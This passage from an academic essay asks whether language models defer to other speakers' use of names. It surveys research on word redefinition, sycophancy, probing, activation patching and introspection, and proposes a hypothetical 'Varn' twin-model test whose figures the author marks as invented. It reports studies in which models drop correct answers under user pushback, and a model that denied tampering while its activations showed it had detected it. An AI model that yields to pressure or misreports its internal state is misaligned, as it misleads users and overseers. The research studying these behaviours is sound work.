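Experiments that redefine words come closer to testing deference, because they change how a word is used and not a belief about the world. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave each of 150 common Mandarin nouns a new English meaning in the prompt. For instance, the word for "programmer" might now mean "apple". Nine models then translated sentences containing these nouns into English, and 75% of the translations used the new meaning. The share was 86% when the sentence suited the new meaning and 64% when it suited the old one. Models also kept the familiar meaning more often for words that are more common in Mandarin text, as expected if repetition in training strengthens a usage.

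One version of the prompt told the model to use what it knew about Mandarin and ignore any newly created rule, and then gave the new definition. This is close to an instruction to defer to Mandarin speakers. Seven of the nine models still used the new meaning in more than half of their translations. This suggests that the usage they had learned barely served as a standard, although the prompt is strange and eight of the nine are older open models.

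GPT-5.5 did better, using the new meaning in 29% of its translations when it was forbidden, and in none when Wu and colleagues let it reason before answering. With reasoning enabled, it used the new meaning more than 99% of the time under the other prompts, which invited or allowed it. The two Qwen models, also with reasoning enabled, used the new meaning almost every time, regardless of the prompt. GPT-5.5 left the usual meaning when it had permission and kept to it when told to, as a speaker who could exit from a practice would. But a system that simply does what users ask would give the same results, since the user's instruction determined which usage to follow in each case.

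In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told the model Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and asked it to complete sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 pairs of words, the redefinition raised the average probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0% to 59%. But when the prompt also included one ordinary sentence about a mouse, the model went back to preferring "mouse" without being instructed to drop the redefinition. The same kind of sentence had almost no effect when there was no redefinition.

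The model seems to have followed the latest example of use, whether or not that example agreed with the text it had learned from. After one example of normal usage, it returned to normal usage without any instruction, as deference would lead it to do. But a sentence that used a word abnormally could also reverse a redefinition. For example, after the model was told that "letter" meant mouse, a sentence with "mouse" where "letter" belonged could have this effect.

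Association can also interfere when a model gets the answer right. Wang's (2026) *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* reports an experiment modelled on the Stroop task, in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in blue. The experiment defined "doctor" as "forest", asked for a related word, and compared how strongly models preferred "forest" to "hospital" with their preference when a neutral word, such as "class", was redefined instead. All 11 model settings preferred "forest" less strongly when the word was "doctor", and in most types of redefinition the effect grew with the strength of the old association. People show such interference too, so it doesn't count against deference, but it does mean that a test should measure how much a model's usage moves as well as whether it ends up correct.

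Models learn invented expressions more easily. GPT-4o correctly interpreted new uses of all ten idioms invented for *Dancing with Deer* (2025), including "to wink at Pringles". *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) reports that image-processing models used an invented name least for objects that already had a familiar one. But a model may already know an invented word. Psychologists have used the nonsense word "wug" for decades, and in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) a Llama model sometimes relied on what it already knew about "wug" instead of the examples it was given.

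Of the five jobs, redefinition bears most directly on exit, but it also bears on selecting. It shows that a model can adopt a new use of a word and then drop it. None of these experiments can show that the model decided to do so, as the aardvark's owner did when he named his pet.

### Giving way to the user

A deferential speaker who has misused a name should accept a good correction and resist a bad one. Many chatbots are poor at resisting bad corrections. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that asking "Are you sure?" made chat models drop correct answers on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording. Researchers call this *sycophancy* and usually attribute it to post-training that has taught models to please people.

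Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that pleasing people is not the main cause of sycophancy, at least for factual questions. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions with a sentence that supported a wrong answer and attributed it to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The models followed apparently credible sources much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a professor supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the professor's.

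They also told the models that either the user or only a private grader would see the reply. If the models were agreeing to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer, but the difference was small. The apparent compliance may therefore come from treating the user's claim as evidence and giving it too much weight. This is harder to tell apart from deference than flattery is, because deferring to sources also means responding to evidence, so a test must establish what the evidence is about.

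Models that resist users' suggestions more also tend to resist suggestions from other sources more. In a comparison that included questions the models had first got wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 looks less sycophantic, but it also deferred less to credible sources.

The rate at which a model changes its answers is hard to interpret, whether low or high. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* explains that a model changes its answer only when a suggestion outweighs how firmly it held that answer, so the rate reflects both. A model that rarely changes its answers may give the user's claim as much weight as one that often does, but have started from firmer answers. Results also depend on the test's format. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports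 that accepting bad corrections and accepting good ones rose and fell together when models had too little space to finish reasoning. With enough space, the two no longer moved together, and accepting good corrections became the larger effect.

Sycophancy is relevant to whether a model has set a standard, because a speaker with a standard should treat some corrections as right and others as wrong. But these experiments test answers to exam questions. If a model is talked out of a correct answer about a river, we can't yet infer anything about what it uses the river's name to refer to.

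### The Varn test

An experiment on deference would have to combine these methods and apply them to a name. The results in the following example are invented. Two models start from the same weights and train on the same text, except that "Varn", a name new to both, refers to a river in one corpus and a chemist in the other. Researchers then give each model 200 neutral openings, such as "People have long disagreed about Varn", and count how many continuations use the name for a river.

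The model trained on the river corpus uses Varn as the name of a river 92% of the time, and the other model does so 6% of the time. The 86-point difference measures covariation. With 200 openings per model, the sampling error on the difference is two or three points, but the training would have to be repeated several times to show how much the difference varies between runs. This part of the test bears on linking. To check that the models are following what the name refers to and not just details, the researchers could add a third corpus in which Varn is still a river but flows through a different country. If they are, river-use should stay near 92%.

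The next part tests how the model responds to correction. The researchers first lead the river model into misusing "Varn" by starting a conversation about chemistry and inserting replies, written as if by the model, in which Varn publishes a paper and wins a prize. The user must not have asked for this use, because a model that follows a user's stipulation, such as calling an aardvark Napoleon, isn't making a mistake. Once the model is using the name for a chemist, the researchers show it either a passage from its own training corpus that uses "Varn" for the river or a user message that just says "No, Varn is a river." They then ask a new question and check whether the model uses "Varn" for the river or the chemist.

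Behavioural tests for deference should count a model's later uses of the name, not its apologies. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models tend to answer false claims ambiguously, surrounding their disagreement with affirmative phrases, so it can be hard to tell from a reply whether the model has accepted a correction. The passage and the assertion should also arrive in the same format, because a difference in format could easily be mistaken for a difference in deference. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes experiments on whether the format of a false claim affects how readily Claude Opus 5 adopts it.

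Suppose the model returns to the river in 80 of 100 conversations with the source passage and 75 of 100 with the bare assertion. The 5-point gap is within sampling error, which suggests compliance, since an unsupported remark had about the same effect as a real example of source usage. Rates of 80% and 15% would suggest deference to sources, since the model would be responding to something in the passage that the user's assertion lacked.

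Neither reading is safe without further test conditions. The user's assertion is true, and a river model already has a strong disposition to use the name that way. People who have slipped also return to normal usage after a brief reminder. So the 80% and 75% figures might come from a model that would accept only correct reminders. To find out, the researchers can wait until the model is using "Varn" properly and have the user write "No, Varn is a chemist." If the model switches in 75% of those conversations too, it is complying. If it switches in 5%, it probably accepted the true assertion because that agreed with what it had learned.

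The 80% and 15% result could have other explanations too. The passage about the river may mention a ferry and a flood, and those words alone might lead the model to use "Varn" for the river again. The researchers could test this with a passage that uses the same words about a river called the Osk. If association explains the result, this passage should work about as well, even though it contains no example of how people use "Varn". The model might also follow any document it sees. To check, the researchers could wait until the river model is using the name correctly, then show it a similar passage in which "Varn" is a chemist. If it switches 80% of the time, it is following whatever text it is given. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that many current models would do this. A careful human reader would probably conclude that there are two Varns, so the researchers should record that answer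 separately and not count it as a failure.

Imitation is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because a model that accurately predicts people who correct themselves would also return to the river. One could train further pairs of models on text in which writers seldom correct themselves and see whether the return rate falls. If it did, the model would have learned to correct itself from its corpus. That still wouldn't settle whether it defers, because children presumably learn to correct themselves from other people too.

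On present evidence, I would not expect most models to show the 80% and 15% pattern. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the rate for credible sources was higher than the rate for users by only 6 points in Opus 5 and 20 points in Sonnet 5. But those rates are for facts, and models may treat names differently.

### Asking the model

Asking a model "When you say 'Varn', do you mean what other people mean by it?" is much easier than testing its behaviour, but gives weak evidence because the answer would be yes in nearly every case. Both twins would say yes, though they use the name for different things. A model that follows whatever its user last told it would also say yes, partly because people in its training text nearly always do and partly because the question is leading.

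Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 98% of models that defer would answer yes, and so would 95% of models that don't. Someone who was 50% confident that a model defers should become just under 51% confident after a yes. If the 80% and 15% pattern turned up in 60% of deferring models and 10% of others, seeing it should raise her confidence from 50% to about 86%.

What models say about themselves also doesn't always match what they do. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Models' reports of which sources they trust match their behaviour somewhat better. In the study of information discernment, models rated the reliability of sources before revising their beliefs. The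 size of the revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with those ratings, which leaves most of the variation in the revisions unexplained.

Shapira and colleagues had a similar problem when they needed to know whether their models had understood who would see the reply. Besides asking the models, they gave them a game in which one option earned points only if the user would receive the reply and the other earned a fixed number regardless, so a model could do well only by acting on the information. The same approach can test how a model uses a name. If a model has to look Varn up in either a list of waterways or a staff directory, it must act on one use of the name, and the right choice is different for each twin.

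## Evidence from inside the model

Two models could give the same answers throughout the Varn test for different reasons. In one, an internal state might encode that its sources use "Varn" for a river, and a second state might encode that the conversation has begun using the name for a chemist. The second state might then cause the model to return to the river in its next sentence. The other model has no such mechanism. It returns to the river because it learned from text by people who correct themselves, which makes that the most likely continuation.

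To a functionalist, only the first model is a good candidate for having a realizer of the deferential intention. To show that a real model resembles it, researchers would have to find a state that represents whose usage the model is following and a state that registers a mismatch between that usage and the model's own, then show that the mismatch changes what the model writes. A substitute for the intention has to meet fewer conditions. For linking, the state that controls the model's use of "Varn" only has to come from the source text and keep working in new sentences. For selecting, something in the model has to keep different bearers of a name apart, whether or not anything represents the people who used the name.

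### Reading a state and changing it

As a model processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the text is about a river. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the rest of the network may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. One way is *activation patching*, copying activations from one run into another, as Du and colleagues did with their statements about Paris and Seattle.

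Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes to predict, from the activations at the line break, the word that would end the second line. This worked in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. They then replaced the activations at the same position with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to that rhyme, though this is a rough figure from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did. The probes could predict the rhyming word from the line break in these two models, but the models were getting the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

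A probe can find information even in a network that has learned nothing. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed the activations of one sentence in a list of nine and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had changed. Early in pretraining, a probe picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. But the probe scored 37.2% even before training, when the weights were random. So if a probe could tell from a model's activations whether it had learned "Varn" from writers on rivers or writers on chemistry, that alone would be weak evidence that the model used the difference.

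A probe's failure to find a state doesn't prove that the state is absent either. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) reports an experiment in which three transformers solved a task perfectly, but probes did not find the expected intermediate state in the one model examined. The information may have been spread out or organized differently. Interventions have a different weakness because they often put a model in a condition it would never reach by itself. The disturbance in Rubin and colleagues' main test was four times as large as the model's typical activations.

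### Names and their bearers

In research on an older model, Claude 3.0 Sonnet, Anthropic split the activations of a middle layer into millions of components, called *features*, and looked at what made each one active. Some features corresponded to specific people and places, such as the chemist Rosalind Franklin and the city of San Francisco. They responded to images as well as to names and descriptions in many languages. This suggests that the model's knowledge of Franklin is organized around her rather than around one spelling of her name.

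However, a feature that responds to both a name and a description doesn't show which of them determines the reference, and in Kripke's cases the name refers to one person while the description fits another. Researchers could train a model on text that credits Gödel with his theorem, then on text that reveals that Schmidt proved it, and see whether the feature for Gödel still responds to his name or responds to Schmidt's instead. If it still responded to Gödel's name, the model would be treating the discovery as Kripke thinks people would.

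Models also have internal states that register whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found patterns of activation in a base model that distinguish athletes and films the model can recall facts about from ones it can't. Changing these patterns in the chat version changed whether it refused to answer, so post-training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku the mechanism that registers whether a name is familiar appears to work separately from the one that retrieves facts about the person or thing named.

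A familiarity signal could lead a model to look up an unfamiliar name, as Luke might. But the signal reflects how much the model has learned, and a speaker can be very familiar with a name and still apply it to the wrong person.

A model also has to keep track of who is who in a text. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models do this with simple lists. Suppose a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. The researchers also ran the model on a rearranged list in which Ann came second and loved pie, and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the activations from the end of this second prompt into the first run, just before the answer. If the activations encoded "the second person in the list", the model would now answer "jam". If they encoded "whatever Ann loves", it would answer "ale",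 and if they pointed directly to pie, it would answer "pie".

Nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights used all three mechanisms. With 20 people in the list, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. A formula that combined all three predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. Because these results come from interventions, they show that the models use this information.

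This is good evidence about how a model selects from a list, but every name in the lists was different. To learn how a model separates two men called David Marsh, researchers would have to put both in one list. The model presumably couldn't distinguish them by looking up an attribute by name, so it would depend more on position, a mechanism that becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists. It would be likely to make mistakes there, such as crediting the botanist with a symphony.

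### Traces of a source

In the experiment with a good and a bad dictionary, a model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains such results by supposing that models infer a source's reliability from whether their other training text agrees with it. If so, some internal state should encode that estimate. Researchers have found a state that encodes when the model learned a name, which is simpler information than a source's reliability.

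Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. Each set was about different famous people, whose names the researchers had replaced with random strings. A probe could tell strings in the first set from strings in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for strings it hadn't been trained on. After further training to report which set a string came from, the model could do so with about 80% accuracy. The researchers then trained the original model on all six sets mixed together for another 30 rounds. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

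A trace like this could help a model choose between "Nur-Sultan" and "Astana", since the later usage is the one to follow. But it records when the model learned a name, not whose usage it learned. It may not even record time itself. The same pattern separated strings the model had seen from strings it hadn't, so it could instead reflect how familiar each string was.

Developers can also train a model to represent its sources. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a method that gives each training dataset its own tag and teaches the model to produce the tag of the dataset behind an answer. A model trained this way might well have a state that represents where its use of "Varn" came from, but ordinary pretraining doesn't include this step.

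A model's opinion of a source may also change as the model learns from it. Llama rated most of a set of false documents as highly artificial before Slocum and colleagues trained it on them. Afterward, it rated documents on the same subjects as more realistic. If a model's opinion of a source improves merely because it has learned from that source, that opinion would be a poor check on what it learned.

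Research on conflicts between a document and a model's memory comes closer to the representation that a realizer needs. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines models that answer a question and then report whether the answer came from a document in the prompt or from their own knowledge. While answering, a model stores activations that it can use later. When the researchers transplanted parts of these stored activations from one run to another, the model's report about its source changed almost as much as when they transplanted all of them. Applying the same patterns while the model was answering changed which source it followed, even when it was instructed to follow the other source. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found a single direction in the activations that determines whether a model follows the context or what it learned in training. Base models have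 this direction too.

Here a state affects both which source the model follows and what it says about which one it follows. But the state only distinguishes a document from memory. A model that followed one group of writers over another would need finer distinctions, because both groups are in its memory. The experiments also concern facts, not what names stand for. And a state could switch the model between sources without representing either, just as railway points determine which town a train reaches without representing the towns.

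Some apparent evidence from inside the model depends on the text alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a test in which a model was given a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and had to predict how strongly its own activations favoured what it had learned over the claim. Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three categories 46% of the time. A probe given only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome", without the model's activations in deeper layers, did so 50% of the time. Transplant experiments are better evidence because they change the activations directly.

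### From an output back to documents

Researchers can trace a model's output back to the text that produced it, instead of looking for a record of the source inside the model. This is usually called *training-data attribution*, and *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes it as linking outputs to specific training samples. One of the main tools, the *influence function*, estimates how an output would have changed if a particular document had been missing from the training text, without retraining the model.

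Suppose the Napoleon corpus has 100 sentences, 90 with "marched" and 10 with "burrowed", and the model has learned these proportions exactly. To estimate the effect of removing one "burrowed" sentence, we need the slope of that sentence's loss, which is how fast the loss rises as the score for "marched" gains on the score for "burrowed". The slope is 0.9, and we divide it by the curvature of the total loss, which is 100 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 9. The gap between the scores should therefore grow by 0.1, which raises the probability of "marched" from 90% to 90.9%. Retraining on the remaining 99 sentences would give 90/99, which is also 90.9%. Removing a "marched" sentence instead would lower the probability by only about 0.1 percentage points.

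In a real model, the slope is a list of billions of numbers and the curvature is a table with billions of rows, so researchers have to approximate.

Other, simpler tools search the training text for passages that match the wording of an output, but a passage can share that wording without having affected the output. *DataDignity* (2026) provides invented documents for testing whether attribution methods can tell a document that supports an answer from one that merely resembles it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) separates four easily confused questions: whether the model trained on a text, whether the text supports the answer, whether it contributed to the answer, and which source the model's behaviour favoured.

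Causally tracing a model's sentence about Peano to documents about Peano would be excellent evidence of linking. If removing those documents would have changed the sentence, the model's usage does not match theirs by accident. Attribution could also help with the blended sentence about David Marsh by tracing "Leeds" to passages about the composer and "moss" to passages about the botanist. This would give Cappelen and Dever's use of Evans's dominant source a measurable basis, at least for models whose training text researchers can inspect.

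But a trail from a model's sentence back to its sources doesn't set a standard for correct use. A photocopy has a perfect trail to its original, and mistakes have trails just as correct uses do. If a model confuses Clara Venturi with Carla, its sentence about Clara will lead back to Carla's documents, and the trail won't show that it ought to have led to Clara's. The amount of influence doesn't set a standard either. In the Napoleon corpus, one sentence by the aardvark's owner has about nine times as much influence on the probability of "marched" as one sentence by a historian, because it is rarer and pushes the probability in the opposite direction. That doesn't make the owner the standard for the model's use of the emperor's name.

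### Planned words and inserted ones

Sita has a thought about an animal before she says "bat". Does a model have anything similar? Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of the rhyming word before the model had written the line. By changing the representation, they could change both the last word and the words leading up to it.

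In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if an internal state causes it both to write a certain word later and to prepare for that word. Their simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before it gets to the noun. In the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, features for "accountant" were already active and made "an" more likely. When the researchers switched such features off, the model chose "an" less often. When they strengthened them in cases the model had got wrong, it chose "an" more often. Smaller models often wrote "a". In couplets, even the larger models rarely shaped a line to lead up to its rhyme.

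Bratman thought that intentions settle an end and make the agent look for means to it. Choosing "an" in order to write "accountant" is a very small case of this. But these plans concern which word to write, and a system that merely predicts what other people would write needs them as much as a speaker who intends to use words as other people do.

Inserting words that a model did not choose makes its intentions easier to study. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" as the model's answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. When he repeated the test and added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations on the earlier sentence, the model more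 often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the inserted word did not have this effect, so whether the model accepts the word seems to depend on its internal state before the word appeared.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, traced a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When asked to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, the model tended to choose the same food each time, and it had settled on a topic before writing its first word. They then started its answer with "Haggis is" and asked whether the answer had been prefilled. Across five subjects, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%. Next, they replaced the stored activations for the question with activations from a question about haggis, so that the inserted text agreed with the stored topic. The probability fell below 1% in four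 subjects and to 16% in the fifth. The replacement also lowered the probability when they made it after the model had finished the answer. The reverse experiment, at least for some timings of the replacement, made the model report that answers it had chosen itself were prefilled.

This has much of the structure that a realizer would need. A stored state determines what the model will write about, something compares the text with that state, and the result affects the model's report. The researchers established each of these steps by intervening. If any state in a language model counts as an intention to discuss something, the stored state is a fair candidate.

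But the model compares its text with its own plan, whereas deference concerns other people's usage. If the woman with the photograph had printed Peano's name under a picture of Frege because she picked up the wrong file, comparing the page with her plan would reveal the mistake. If she had planned to use that picture because she thought it showed Peano, the page would match her plan. Likewise, a model that has confused Clara Venturi with Carla will write what it planned to write. To catch this mistake, it would need to compare its plan with how the sources use the name.

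In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that recent models often return to their usual answers after an inserted one, without mentioning that the inserted answer wasn't theirs. The models are returning to their own baseline, though this looks like correction.

### The error signal in training and after it

G. and Lindsey found a counterpart to the pretraining loss inside the finished model, a state they call *surprise* that tracks how improbable the model had considered the latest token in its context. Pushing the activations toward high surprise spread the model's next prediction over more tokens, and pushing them toward low surprise narrowed it. Several other states were just as easy to read from the activations but had hardly any effect on the output.

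Surprise and loss measure the same thing. In pretraining, a high loss is treated as the model's mistake, and the training program adjusts the model. In a finished model, the surprising token may come from a user, a document or the model's own last step, and the weights stay the same. If the model wrote the token itself, the mistake could be in the token, just as the mistake is in the basket when what Anscombe's shopper buys doesn't match his list.

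A well-trained model's expectations are close to its sources' usage, so surprise might serve as a rough check against the sources, much as people without a dictionary rely on their memory of how others speak. But surprise, like the loss, doesn't distinguish an odd use of a name from an odd fact. For the river model, "The Varn froze in June" and "Varn won a prize for chemistry" may be equally improbable, though only the second sentence misuses the name. And G. and Lindsey measured an effect on the model's uncertainty, which is far from a return to the right use.

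Some research on whether models can detect changes in their own activations runs into a similar difficulty. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the researcher added concepts to the activations of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Under the best conditions, the models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and they never claimed to detect one when nothing had been added. Singh and colleagues suspected that such models detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept but nobody edited its activations, and four open models often classified these as tampering. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injected concept without reliably identifying it, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

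*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that the most capable models have some privileged access to their own dispositions, which outside observers lack. Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that said it had not been tampered with, although its activations contained clear signs that it had detected the tampering. This denial matters less for deference, because a model could correct a departure from source usage without reporting it. It matters more whether the state behind such detection responds to anything odd, because it would then be a poor detector of misused names.

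Much of this self-monitoring seems to come from post-training. G. and Lindsey found that OLMo-3 32B didn't predict its own text more confidently than other models' text until post-training began, and Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, attribute the detection of injected concepts largely to post-training, though Rubin and colleagues' model learned during pretraining to locate disturbances. A model learns in pretraining to use names as its sources do, but the mechanisms that most resemble an intention may come mainly from post-training, which never compares the model's usage with those sources. That would make it harder to credit models with an intention to defer.

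### When a state would count as a deferential intention

The topic Llama settled on lasted for one answer. A deferential intention is more like one of Bratman's policies, because it covers every name a speaker has borrowed and persists between uses. So a state that realized such an intention should play the same role for "Varn", "Peano" and "arthritis". If each name had its own corrective habit, the model might have no state that realizes a general intention.

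The twin models from the Varn test could help researchers look for such a state. They would lead the river model into using "Varn" for a chemist and look for a state that becomes active after this misuse but not after an odd fact about the river. If that state registers departures from source usage, suppressing it should stop the model from returning to the river after a slip, but the model should still give the river's length correctly and correct a false statement about it. Activating the state after a correct use should make the model question that use or look up the name. In the chemist model, the same state should respond to uses of "Varn" for a river. This last result would be especially informative because the two models differ only in their source text, so if the state marked opposite uses as mistakes in the two models, that difference would come from their sources.

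Singh and colleagues would probably ask for more. They point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold could be accurate without monitoring anything as such. In their view, a state isn't about another state just because the two covary. They compare real self-monitoring to a computer program that can obtain descriptions of its own values, rather than only use them as an ordinary program does. By analogy, a model would have to represent its use of "Varn" as a use, and as one that differs from other people's.

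It seems too much to require that an intention to defer represent itself as deferring. That would probably rule out small children and the woman who has said "arthritis" for forty years, and nobody has located a state in her brain that records whose usage she follows. If researchers found a state that passed the Varn tests in a model, its failure to represent itself as deferring would be a weak reason to deny that it was an intention. A better reason would be that it had no connection with anything else the model was trying to do.
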